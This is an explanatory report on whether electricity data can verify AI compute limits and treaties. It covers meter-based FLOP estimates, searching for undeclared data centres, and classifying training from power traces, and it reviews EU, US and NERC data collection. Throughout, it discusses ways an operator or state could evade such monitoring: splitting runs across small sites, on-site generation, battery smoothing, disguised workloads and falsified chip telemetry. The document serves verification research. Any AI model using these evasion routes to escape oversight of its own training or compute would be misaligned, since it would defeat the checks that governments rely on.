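Rules on AI usually apply to a single training run or model, while a meter records the total electricity used behind a grid connection. The 281 GWh in the example could have gone to one run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP or to thirty runs of 10²⁵, some of them failed experiments. Several companies may also share a building. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and the owner, SpaceXAI, as users of Colossus 2, so even a perfect estimate of the computing done there would not show how much training any one of them had done.

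The opposite problem is a run that spans several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government trying to evade a treaty could spread training over many groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each. At 1.29 kW per chip, each group of H100s would draw about 6.5 MW, and twenty groups would match the example site if they worked together equally well. A run could therefore exceed the upper limit calculated from one site's meter.

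### Which forecasting errors carry over?

An inspector uses Koomey's identity in reverse, multiplying electricity use by efficiency to estimate computing, whereas a forecaster divides computing by efficiency to estimate electricity use. A mistake about efficiency therefore throws off both estimates by the same factor, but in opposite directions. Someone who assumed H100s where Blackwell chips were running would forecast 70% too much electricity for a given amount of computing, and would infer about 40% too little computing from a given amount of electricity.

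Two mistakes made in forecasting electricity use also affect estimates of training based on meter readings. One is misjudging how hard machines work, since idle servers use electricity without doing any training. The other is misjudging what the reading covers, since a campus meter, like some national totals, may include conventional servers, offices or a cryptocurrency mine.

The largest forecasting errors do not carry over. An inspector looking at last year's electricity use does not need to know how fast demand for AI will grow, whether a developer has asked three utilities to connect the same project, or how late the building will open. Nor does better software distort the conversion much. A program that needs half as many operations also uses roughly half as much electricity, so the number of operations per kilowatt-hour stays about the same. (The developer can get a better model out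 of those operations, which matters for other reasons.)

Estimates for future sites are subject to both kinds of error. In October 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection of the computing capacity of a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by 39%. It had assumed that all the chips would be Rubins, Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell, and now expects about half of them to be Blackwells. Once the site is running, the owner will have chosen its chips, but outsiders may still not know which ones.

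The incentives differ too. Developers in a utility's queue gain from a high estimate of their electricity use, but anyone breaking a limit on training would want the amount of computing to look small, and could claim to have older chips or to be mostly running finished models.

Forecasters can eventually check their predictions, at least roughly, but inspectors can't check their estimates of training unless the operator discloses its records. Regulators could measure the method's accuracy by asking a few cooperative companies for their chip counts, meter readings and training logs, and comparing the estimates with the true totals before relying on the method elsewhere.

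## Can electricity data reveal an undeclared AI data centre?

Inspectors can read meters only at data centres they already know about, and a government that wanted to break a treaty on AI would probably leave at least one site off the list it gave them. Several proposals therefore use electricity to search for undeclared sites, meaning data centres whose operators have not reported them to the authority entitled to know about them. AI chips run day and night and turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so a large site should stand out in a utility's records, and satellites should be able to see its power lines and cooling equipment.

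### How the search would work

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include energy monitoring among ten ways to check whether a country is keeping to a treaty. A foreign government could obtain grid data through espionage, or use its own devices to measure activity on the grid. They also recommend infrared images, because large amounts of heat are hard to hide. But they warn that coarse electricity measurements may catch only large violations.

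Energy monitoring has a precedent in economics, where researchers compared China's reported economic growth with its energy use and suggested that the official figures were exaggerated. They used national totals, which are too coarse to reveal a data centre, since even a 1 GW site would account for only 0.2% of US electricity use. To find a site, an investigator needs records for individual customers, or at least for small parts of the grid.

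Scher and colleagues are fairly confident that large sites can be found. In the plan that accompanies their draft treaty, they write that data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need roughly 10 MW, typically have visible substations and give off distinctive heat. Sites with hundreds of thousands of chips also need large transmission lines, which show up even in public satellite images. An operator could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. Inspectors would then visit every place with unexplained electricity use, and might even visit all aluminium smelters in case someone had secretly converted one into a data centre.

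Scher and colleagues also rate each search method by the size of site it can find. For sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, they rate power monitoring as very useful to international inspectors and somewhat useful to a country's own authorities, who have other sources such as chip sales records. They give it no rating for sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer. This is a serious gap, because by their own figures a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed their proposed limit on training in about 12 days.

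Scher and Thiergart are more sceptical. They mention power-grid analysis and infrared images, which might reveal a building that stays at nearly the same temperature all day. But they think a treaty shouldn't depend on finding secret data centres or AI chips hidden among ordinary servers, because a state could too easily conceal them. They would rather track the chips from the factory onwards. They concede that searching for buildings may work if inspectors need to find only sites with more than 50,000 chips. A site with 50,000 H100s would draw about 65 MW.

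### From 10 MW down to 0.1 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site can get before each method fails. They compared sites of three sizes with ordinary buildings, assuming at first that nobody was trying to hide them:

| | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cooling equipment | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
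| Where similar equipment is found | Much larger buildings | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 43% of US commercial buildings |
| Customers with similar electricity use | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, other data centres | Hospitals, cold stores, telephone exchanges | Millions of US businesses |

Cooling equipment is the main clue in overhead images. A 10 MW site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers that usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cooling tower alone is weak evidence, since 3% of a million smaller buildings is still 30,000. The data centre stands out because it has a tall row of towers on the ground beside a small building. Operators of sites below 5–10 MW have no economic reason to install such equipment, so those sites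 lack this clue. A 0.1 MW data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

The evidence that satellites can find 10 MW sites comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

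Four sites is a small sample. A classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites it identified correctly, or how often it mistook another building for a data centre. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure depends on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Disguised sites would be harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

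More efficient chips also make a data centre harder to find, because satellites detect its heat and cooling equipment, and each new generation of chips does more computing for the same heat. At the ratio of power to computing that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, the computing equipment for 10,000 H100-equivalents already needs only 8.5 MW. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, the same amount of computing will need about a tenth as much power in five years (1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5), and a site that stands out today would have heat and cooling equipment more like a supermarket's.

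### How many false alarms?

Even at 10 MW, many legitimate businesses use electricity steadily all day. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many in China and many that companies run for themselves. They also cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, averaging 75 MW of capacity. If all the mines are above 10 MW, the total is 472 to 1,462 sites.

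Suppose that a regulator screens all of them for hidden AI chips, using electricity records. Nobody has measured how accurate such a screen would be, so the error rates here are assumptions. If it wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, the result is:

- 472 × 5% = 24 false alarms
- 1,462 × 5% = 73 false alarms

Suppose also that one hidden AI site is among them, and that the screen has a 90% chance of flagging it. Any given alarm then has only a 1–4% chance of pointing to the hidden site. In the larger group, for example, the screen would produce on average 73 false alarms and 0.9 true ones.

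Inspectors could still visit 73 sites, so the screen would be useful if countries let them in. It would cut the list of places to visit by about 95%. The true number of false alarms would be higher, though, because the calculation leaves out mines outside the United States, as well as smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. A regulator could skip customers whose business it knows well, but would then miss any AI chips hidden inside those businesses.

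The problem gets much worse as sites get smaller:

| Size of site | Group screened | False alarms at 1% | False alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | 472–1,462 data centres and mines | 5–15 | 24–73 |
| Above 1 MW | 1,325–30,000 data centres | 13–300 | 66–1,500 |
| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 data centres | 100–300 | 500–1,500 |
| About 0.1 MW | Each million ordinary businesses | 10,000 | 50,000 |

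The 1 MW row has a wide range because Koopmanschap and Barten have no direct count of data centres above that size. They infer only that the number is between the counts for 10 MW and 0.1 MW. It is hard to see how a screen based on electricity records could ever keep false alarms down to 73 in a million ordinary businesses (0.007%) when a cold store and a small data centre both draw 100 kW around the clock.

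### What the grid's records leave out

A utility's records do not cover electricity that a data centre generates for itself. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would make it relatively easy to hide a site of any size from power monitoring. On-site generation is becoming more common because developers in the United States are tired of waiting for grid connections. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply around 15–27 GW to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. As these plants spread, a large industrial building without a large grid connection will look less suspicious.

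But a power plant is fairly easy to see. The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas supply must install 30–70% more generating capacity than it would otherwise need, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. A 100 MW site would therefore need 130–170 MW of generators and a matching fuel supply. The IEA tracked US projects of this kind by satellite and found that about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. This is good evidence that satellites can make up for missing grid records when developers build openly. Scher and Thiergart believe, however, that a determined state could generate a substantial amount of power in secret.

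Shared buildings pose a different problem because the utility knows about the building but not about every tenant. If a building draws 50 MW and one tenant uses 5 MW of it for AI, the building's meter shows only the total. The tenant's chips would also be hard to spot from above, because the building already has the cooling equipment of a large data centre. AI-focused data centres used only about a third of all data centres' electricity in 2025, so an undeclared tenant could hide among a great deal of other computing.

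Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could also avoid detection by splitting a training run between small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s would draw about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and satellites have not proved reliable at detecting sites that small. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) similarly concludes that grid monitoring and satellites can track the largest sites, but that heat and electricity use would not reveal small, scattered ones. A company free to choose would usually prefer a single large site because training across several is less efficient, but a treaty gives anyone who wants to break it a reason to accept the lower efficiency.

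The last difficulty is political. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods that a country can use without its rival's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten disagree, because the records belong to utilities and a hostile state can refuse to hand them over. Spies may be able to obtain the records, but a treaty body could hardly publish stolen records as proof, and the state could claim that they were false. Scher and colleagues argue that electricity data are less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier for countries to share. That is probably true between governments that both want the treaty to work. If a state refuses all access, other countries have to rely on satellites and espionage. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the state can close its airspace to them.

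### Combining several sources

Most supporters of energy monitoring accept these limits and reply that nobody would use it alone. Wasil and colleagues compare a good inspection system to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers holes in the others. The arithmetic can be favourable. Suppose that an analysis of satellite images also flags 90% of hidden sites and 5% of innocent ones, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the electricity screen. If inspectors visit only the sites that both methods flag:

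- false alarms fall to 0.25% (5% × 5%), or between one and four sites out of 472–1,462
- the chance of catching the hidden site falls to 81% (90% × 90%)

If inspectors visit every site that either method flags, they have a 99% chance of catching the undeclared AI data centre, but they also get between 46 and 143 false alarms. In practice, the two methods would often make the same mistakes. An ordinary data centre uses a lot of electricity and has large cooling towers, so both methods could easily flag it by mistake. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centres from others by satellite. To tell them apart, inspectors need information about the chips from a source such as sales records, an employee or a visit.

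Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI data centres, the source of the estimates for Colossus 2 and Horinger, gives some idea of what combining different kinds of evidence can achieve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that its researchers look for candidate sites in news reports, permits and company documents, then estimate each site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* combines images of a Google site in Nebraska with regulatory filings and information about which chips were available. It estimates that the site has 237 MW of computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user.

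Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the sites in the catalogue contain 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, so the other 85% are not necessarily hard to find. The search's reliance on public information is a more important limitation than its coverage. The search shows that a small group of outsiders can find and measure large data centres that nobody is hiding, which is easier than finding one that a government wants to keep secret.

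Epoch AI is more cautious than the 10 MW figure would suggest, even about openly built sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes its warning that it may miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. The 10 MW and 100 MW figures are compatible because Clymer's classifier had to recognise a data centre in an image, whereas a search must first find the right building in a whole country. Electricity records could help most with that search, by showing analysts where to look.

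The IEA also uses satellites to track the construction of data centres designed for AI, and reports that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months. It is encouraging that an international body already does this, but such rapid growth means that maps quickly go out of date. A complete list of these sites from 18 months ago would cover less than a third of today's capacity.

Counting chips gives a separate check on how much could be missing. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, because a site with a million H100s would draw about 1.3 GW, making it one of the largest in the world and almost impossible to conceal. The limit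 may also be too low, because inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. A company or government could declare most of its chips and keep some elsewhere.

Combining sources should help against scattered training too. If an operation uses 20 sites and inspectors have an independent 10% chance of finding each one, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Every extra site also needs builders, technicians and suppliers who might talk. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several methods together would make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also produced the draft treaty, so this is not an outside opinion.)

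The 88% figure depends heavily on each site's chance of detection being independent of the others. If inspectors relied on satellites and electricity records, they might miss all 20 sites for the same reason, just as the classifier missed all four small data centres. Informants and sales records are more promising because they do not depend on a site's size in the same way, although a small site employs fewer people who could report it. An inspector who found one 6 MW site would still have to show that it was part of something bigger.

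Confirming that a site is an undeclared AI data centre usually requires an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images and public information with inspections of suspect sites, but predicts that even inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden data centre whose staff kept the secret. For large sites, electricity data can reduce thousands of possible locations to a few dozen that inspectors could visit within months. For sites of 1 MW or less, inspectors relying on electricity data would mostly end up visiting hospitals and cold stores.

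## Can power readings at a known site show what its chips are doing?

Inspectors could install their own meters at a declared site, but they would want to know what its chips are doing as well as how much electricity it uses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would restrict large training runs but allow inference, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart. Training and inference produce different patterns of power use. In 2026 several researchers showed they could recognise these patterns on single machines, but none tested a large cluster.

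### Why training has a rhythm

The thousands of chips that train a large model work in steps. Each chip processes its share of the data, and then they all exchange results, update the model and start the next step together. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the cluster's power use rises and falls with each step.

An outside meter can pick this up because the chips work in time with each other. Suppose that the draw of each of 10,000 chips varies by 300 W:

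- 10,000 × 300 W = a swing of 3 MW, if they all rise and fall together
- √10,000 × 300 W = about 30 kW, if each varies at random

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models training using published measurements. In the model, a training step takes about a second. The chips calculate for 55–80% of that time, and power drops by about 30% while they exchange data. An earlier study, quoted in a page of technical notes called *training vs inference*, found that training can swing a site's power by up to 37.5% of its provisioned level within two seconds. The IEA reports that server load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. It attributes rapid swings to both training and inference, so a large swing does not prove that a site is training a model.

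Training also pauses when the chips save a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the developer can return to after a fault. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these pauses and the exchanges between chips can cut a site's power from nearly full to 20–25% within seconds, and that power recovers just as quickly. Otherwise the chips stay busy for days or months.

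During inference, each user request draws a short burst of power while the model reads the prompt, then less power for a longer period while it writes the answer. Requests arrive at different times, so the bursts largely average out across many servers. The site's total power use then rises and falls with user demand over the day and the week. Berkeley Lab assumed low utilisation for inference servers because of the quiet periods in this pattern.

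Real machines do not always fit this description. Xie and colleagues analysed recordings from single servers in which a training step took 10–13 seconds, and inference also followed a pattern that repeated about every 0.75 seconds. They had only five recordings and warn against treating the patterns as universal.

### Where to put the meter

Inspectors could measure power at four points, and each gives a different level of detail.

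| Point | Time resolution | What the readings can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Usually 15 minutes to an hour for billing; many readings a second with special instruments | Steady use from use that follows the day |
| Building | About ten readings a second with an added meter | One dominant training run from inference, in simulations |
| Rack | About ten readings a second with an added meter | Probably racks that work in step from racks that do not, though the 2026 experiments did not test this |
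| Chip | One reading a second from built-in counters; up to ten million from a probe | Training, inference and other computing, in tests on up to eight chips |

A billing meter averages hundreds of training steps into one number. Even readings every few minutes are hard to interpret, as Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, found with records from a 448-GPU cluster at MIT. The GPUs drew 31 kW on average, but the total could change by 28 kW within five minutes. Changes in the number of GPUs in use explained only 31% of the variation between five-minute readings. The rest came from changes within jobs that were already running. So an inspector with a perfect timetable of jobs would still struggle to explain the readings. (The study was about forecasting, and its records date from 2021, before today's large language models.)

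The grid has faster instruments. Mughees and colleagues describe how the utility Dominion traced an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second in northern Virginia to a single data-centre campus. This shows that engineers can trace a fast electrical pattern to one site, although Dominion's engineers were not trying to identify the site's workload.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a building's meter would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, to detect training. In their simulations, taking one reading a second cut the detection rate from nearly 100% to 33%, because the readings kept falling at similar points in the one-second training step. Averaging each reading over a full second cut the rate to 32%, because each reading then covered both the high-power and low-power parts of the step.

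Measuring closer to the chips gives more detail but takes far more equipment. Nvidia's newest racks each hold 72 chips and draw about 210 kW, so a site with 100 MW of computing equipment would need roughly 500 rack meters or 34,000 chip probes. Inspectors could monitor a random sample of racks or chips instead, as long as the operator could not move work away from the monitored machines.

### What the experiments found

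The broadest test used readings that Nvidia's chips already provide. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 162 workloads on nine types of GPU, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Their classifier used nine counters, including power, temperature and memory use, and distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they left one ordinary workload at a time out of the data used to build it, its accuracy on the missing workload averaged 97.6%. Its accuracy on GPU types they left out was at least 99%.

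These figures overstate how well power metering works, since eight of the nine counters measure something other than power. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings that contained no training. At a site with 34,000 chips that ran only inference, one round of readings could produce about 1,000 false alarms. Inspectors could reduce this number by looking for alarms that persist and affect many chips at once. A bigger problem is that the operator's own software reads the counters and could report false values, so Rahman and Tajdari's method depends on secure hardware that does not exist yet.

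A probe that belongs to the inspectors avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Using only the current, their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model, a step that needs a lot of memory traffic but little arithmetic. They took ten million readings a second, but keeping only one in 256 hardly reduced the accuracy. They did not test whether the classifier works on another chip.

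*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, inspectors record its supply current while it does that work, and a monitor later flags any current that looks different from the recording. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training inserted into declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

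That false-alarm rate mostly reflects idle time. The chip ran inference for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the true rate during inference could be as high as six alarms an hour. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, and ordinary scientific computing set the monitor off almost continuously. Kimpson used one small model, but a commercial site might run dozens. Inspectors would have to record each kind of work over several days, because with a recording from a single session the monitor flagged 29% of the same work on other days. If the recording is incomplete or the operator has interfered with it, the monitor can also miss training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and test the monitor regularly with known training runs.

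Detecting training from a whole building's power readings has been tested only in simulation. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site where one large job used 90% of the computing power and eight smaller ones shared the rest. Their program looks for the rhythm of training and tracks it as it drifts, as it does in real runs when a chip overheats or the network gets congested. It recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a compliant site would set it off about three times a day. Combining the periods into one daily test cut false alarms to about one per thousand days or slightly more.

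The recordings that Xie and colleagues analysed suggest these results may be too optimistic. The program searches for steps lasting 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it could miss training with 10-second steps unless someone widened the search. Inference in the recordings had a rhythm of 0.75 seconds, which is within that range, whereas the simulation assumes inference has no fixed rhythm. At a large site, many servers running out of step might blur that rhythm, but only measurements can settle this. Kimpson and colleagues plan to study many GPUs with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

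The researchers also tested training disguised as other work. The disguises reduced detection to below half in the worst cases at chip level, and many of them made training slower or less efficient.

### Smoothing, mixed workloads and new chips

Utilities dislike rapid swings in demand, so data centres are installing equipment to smooth them. The IEA expects that data centres could have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, about a fifth of the average power it projects data centres will draw. Operators can also smooth the load with software that limits chips' power or changes when jobs run.

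Smoothing power swings that repeat every second takes very little stored energy. A hypothetical 100 MW training cluster that drops to 70 MW for 0.3 seconds of every second averages 91 MW. To keep the grid draw at that average, a battery would have to supply 9 MW for the other 0.7 seconds, which is less than 2 kWh. A site's batteries could therefore remove the pattern from readings at the grid connection even if no one intended to hide it. Kimpson and colleagues point out that inspectors could meter the power between the battery and the chips, or meter the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meters have to go there too.

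Mixed workloads make a building's readings harder to interpret. A site may be allowed to fine-tune models (adjust existing ones with a little extra training) or to do training below a legal limit, and each produces its own pattern of power use. Some other permitted work, such as large batches of inference that no user is waiting for, is regular enough to look like training. The power controls on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, also produce a slow oscillation that could cause a false alarm.

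Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that a large fraction of the computing is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts. A classifier could therefore correctly label most of a site's work as inference even though all of it served one training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge. A rule that counts the computing used for training would have to specify whether generating these attempts counts, and a power meter can't show what the operator did with them.

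New hardware may be easier to handle. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked well on new GPU types when they trained it on data from eight others. When they used data from just one consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%. All the chips in these experiments came from Nvidia, so the results are weak evidence about sites that use other chips, such as New Carlisle, which has Amazon's, or Horinger, which has Huawei's.

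### Checking what an operator declares

Inspectors have an easier task if they don't have to work out a site's activity from power alone. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare how they use their chips and that inspectors test those declarations. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers:

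- security features built into the chips
- devices that copy some of the data passing between chips, known as network taps
- sensors that measure power and other physical signals
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of intelligence agencies

Power sensors help inspectors check that a known site is not doing undeclared work. Such work could slow the declared jobs, raise power use above what those jobs need, or produce an unexpected pattern of power use. But sensors can't confirm that the declared work took place. To check that, inspectors would re-run random parts of it on chips they trust and compare the results.

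The two checks work together. Suppose an operator declares only inference, and after re-running a sample the inspectors calculate that it should draw 60 MW on average. Over 90 days the meter shows an average of 90 MW:

- 90 MW − 60 MW = 30 MW unexplained
- 30 MW × 2,160 hours = 65 GWh
- 65 GWh ÷ 91 GWh × 10²⁶ FLOP = about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the site trained a model on H100s

The gap might have an innocent cause, such as servers that draw more than expected when idle, but it gives inspectors a specific question to ask. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate from measurements on A100s that a power total alone might, in the worst case, leave room for hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. They calculate that re-running declared work under tight restrictions could cut that to about 6%.

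Network taps give evidence that batteries can't hide. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data in regular patterns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists these patterns among the signs of large-scale training, along with the number of chips and steady, near-peak use. Inspectors could record a random sample of the traffic and check whether it fits the declared work. This is more intrusive than metering, because the traffic may contain trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the devices and limit what information can leave the site.

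Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that identifying chips' activities from power use would probably be difficult against a determined state, but easier if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code. The 2026 experiments make the method look more promising on single chips but do not resolve their doubts about large sites. Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the network. Inspectors could, for instance, allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The slow connections could still carry text from a finished model, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in ordinary training.

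Baker and colleagues are hopeful about the scheme as a whole but say that operators could probably get around its technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Engineers still have to design sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, predict how much power a declared job should use, and find ways to detect faked declarations. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could start much sooner. Baker and Kulp have since worked on several of the 2026 studies, so much of the evidence for power sensors comes from people who proposed them.

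## What electricity data do governments already collect?

Governments and grid operators collect information about data centers, mostly to save energy or prevent blackouts. The European Union requires yearly reports. The United States has voluntary surveys and a set of binding rules that await federal approval. Few governments require operators to declare what their chips are doing, which anyone overseeing AI would want to know.

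### Europe's yearly returns

Since 2024, operators in the EU have had to report on every data centre whose computing equipment has a combined rated power of at least 500 kW. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and implements part of the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. Operators must file a separate return for each location by 15 May, covering the previous calendar year.

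Each return lists the site's name, municipality, owner and operator. It also gives the computing equipment's rated power and annual electricity use, and the whole site's annual energy use, so a reader can calculate the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE). Operators must measure every energy supply, including backup generators, so the returns should cover on-site generation, which a utility's records leave out.

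The 500 kW threshold is low. At 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, it is enough power for about 390 of these chips (500 ÷ 10.2 × 8), far too few for satellites to find reliably. However, the returns depend on operators reporting honestly.

They also give a faint hint of what a site does. Suppose that a site's computing equipment has a rated power of 20 MW and used 115 GWh in a year:

- 115 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours = an average draw of 13.1 MW
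- 13.1 MW ÷ 20 MW = 66% of rated power

Berkeley Lab's assumptions imply that servers would average about 66% of their rated power if they only trained models and about 31% if they only ran inference. This site therefore looks more like one used for training, but scientific computing or well-scheduled inference could produce the same figure. The information also arrives late, since a training run that ended in March 2026 would first affect a return due in May 2027.

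The returns have gaps. In the first round, operators could omit their energy use if they had a technical reason and explained it. Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, reports continuing problems with the data in *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) and says that worries about confidentiality compromised the second round.

Each member state can see the forms submitted from its own territory, and the Commission can see all of them. Both must keep figures for individual sites confidential and publish only national and EU totals. The Netherlands nevertheless passed a law requiring publication and posted all its 2024 forms online. According to the Uptime Institute, operators fear that other countries will do the same.

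More information about individual data centres may soon become public. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a rating scheme that covers each site's energy and water use, among other things. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels should appear in 2027, after the European Parliament and the Council have had time to object. The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

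### An energy figure for each model

The EU's AI Act requires energy data on models instead of buildings. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, such as a large language model, must document the model's known or estimated energy consumption, the computation used to train it, and how long training took. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model counts as a systemic risk, which depends mainly on a compute threshold. Developers have to hand over the documents only if a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, asks for them.

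The energy figure is a poor check on the computation figure, because a developer that does not know how much energy it used may estimate it from the computing resources. If it calculates 91 GWh from a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, the two figures will agree even if the 10²⁶ is wrong.

Site returns would provide a better check. If a developer documented 91 GWh for a run at one EU site within one year, and the site's return showed that its computing equipment used only 60 GWh that year, at least one of the figures would be wrong. But the Act does not require the developer to name the data centre, and sites outside the EU file no returns.

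### American surveys

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, started collecting data from data centres in 2026 with three voluntary pilots. The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and planned to ask each about at least one site. The questions cover yearly electricity use, on-site generation, cooling, PUE, floor area and servers, though each company answers only some of them.

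The EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April letter that a second round of pilots would add at least three states and that both rounds should be complete by 30 September. It planned to develop a compulsory national survey after that, but gave no date. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that the pilots cover only a fraction of US data centres. The pilots could not produce a national total even if every company replied, because a company with twenty sites may report on only one.

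The agency has reason to be careful because in 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners and then had to stop, according to a Reuters report by Kearney. A mining company and an industry group had sued, and the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had already received. A survey that goes through public comment first will take longer but should be harder to challenge.

### The May 2026 alert

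Grid operators have a more urgent need for data. When grid voltage dips, a data centre's protective equipment may switch the site to its own backup power within moments. If many sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has far too much electricity. In *Information Is Power*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov reports that this happened in Virginia, where 60 data centres disconnected together and operators had to cut power plants' output quickly.

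The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules under federal supervision, asked grid companies in 2025 how they were dealing with such customers. It concluded that most lacked adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026 it followed up with an alert at its highest level, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026). The alert lists seven actions for the organisations that plan and run the grid. The first is to collect detailed data from each data centre, including:

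- its minimum and maximum draw in each season
- how fast its draw can rise or fall
- the share that goes to computing equipment
- its on-site generation
- what the site is for, such as AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, with percentages if it has several uses

NERC also wants planners to review a site again if its owner converts it to a significantly different use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. An AI regulator would also want to know about such a conversion.

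The alert required recipients to report their progress on these actions, but not to take them. They had to answer 33 questions by 3 August, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Later that month, Henry and Quigley told a Texas working group that NERC was still reviewing the answers for an autumn report to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) (*Texas RE Update*, 2026).

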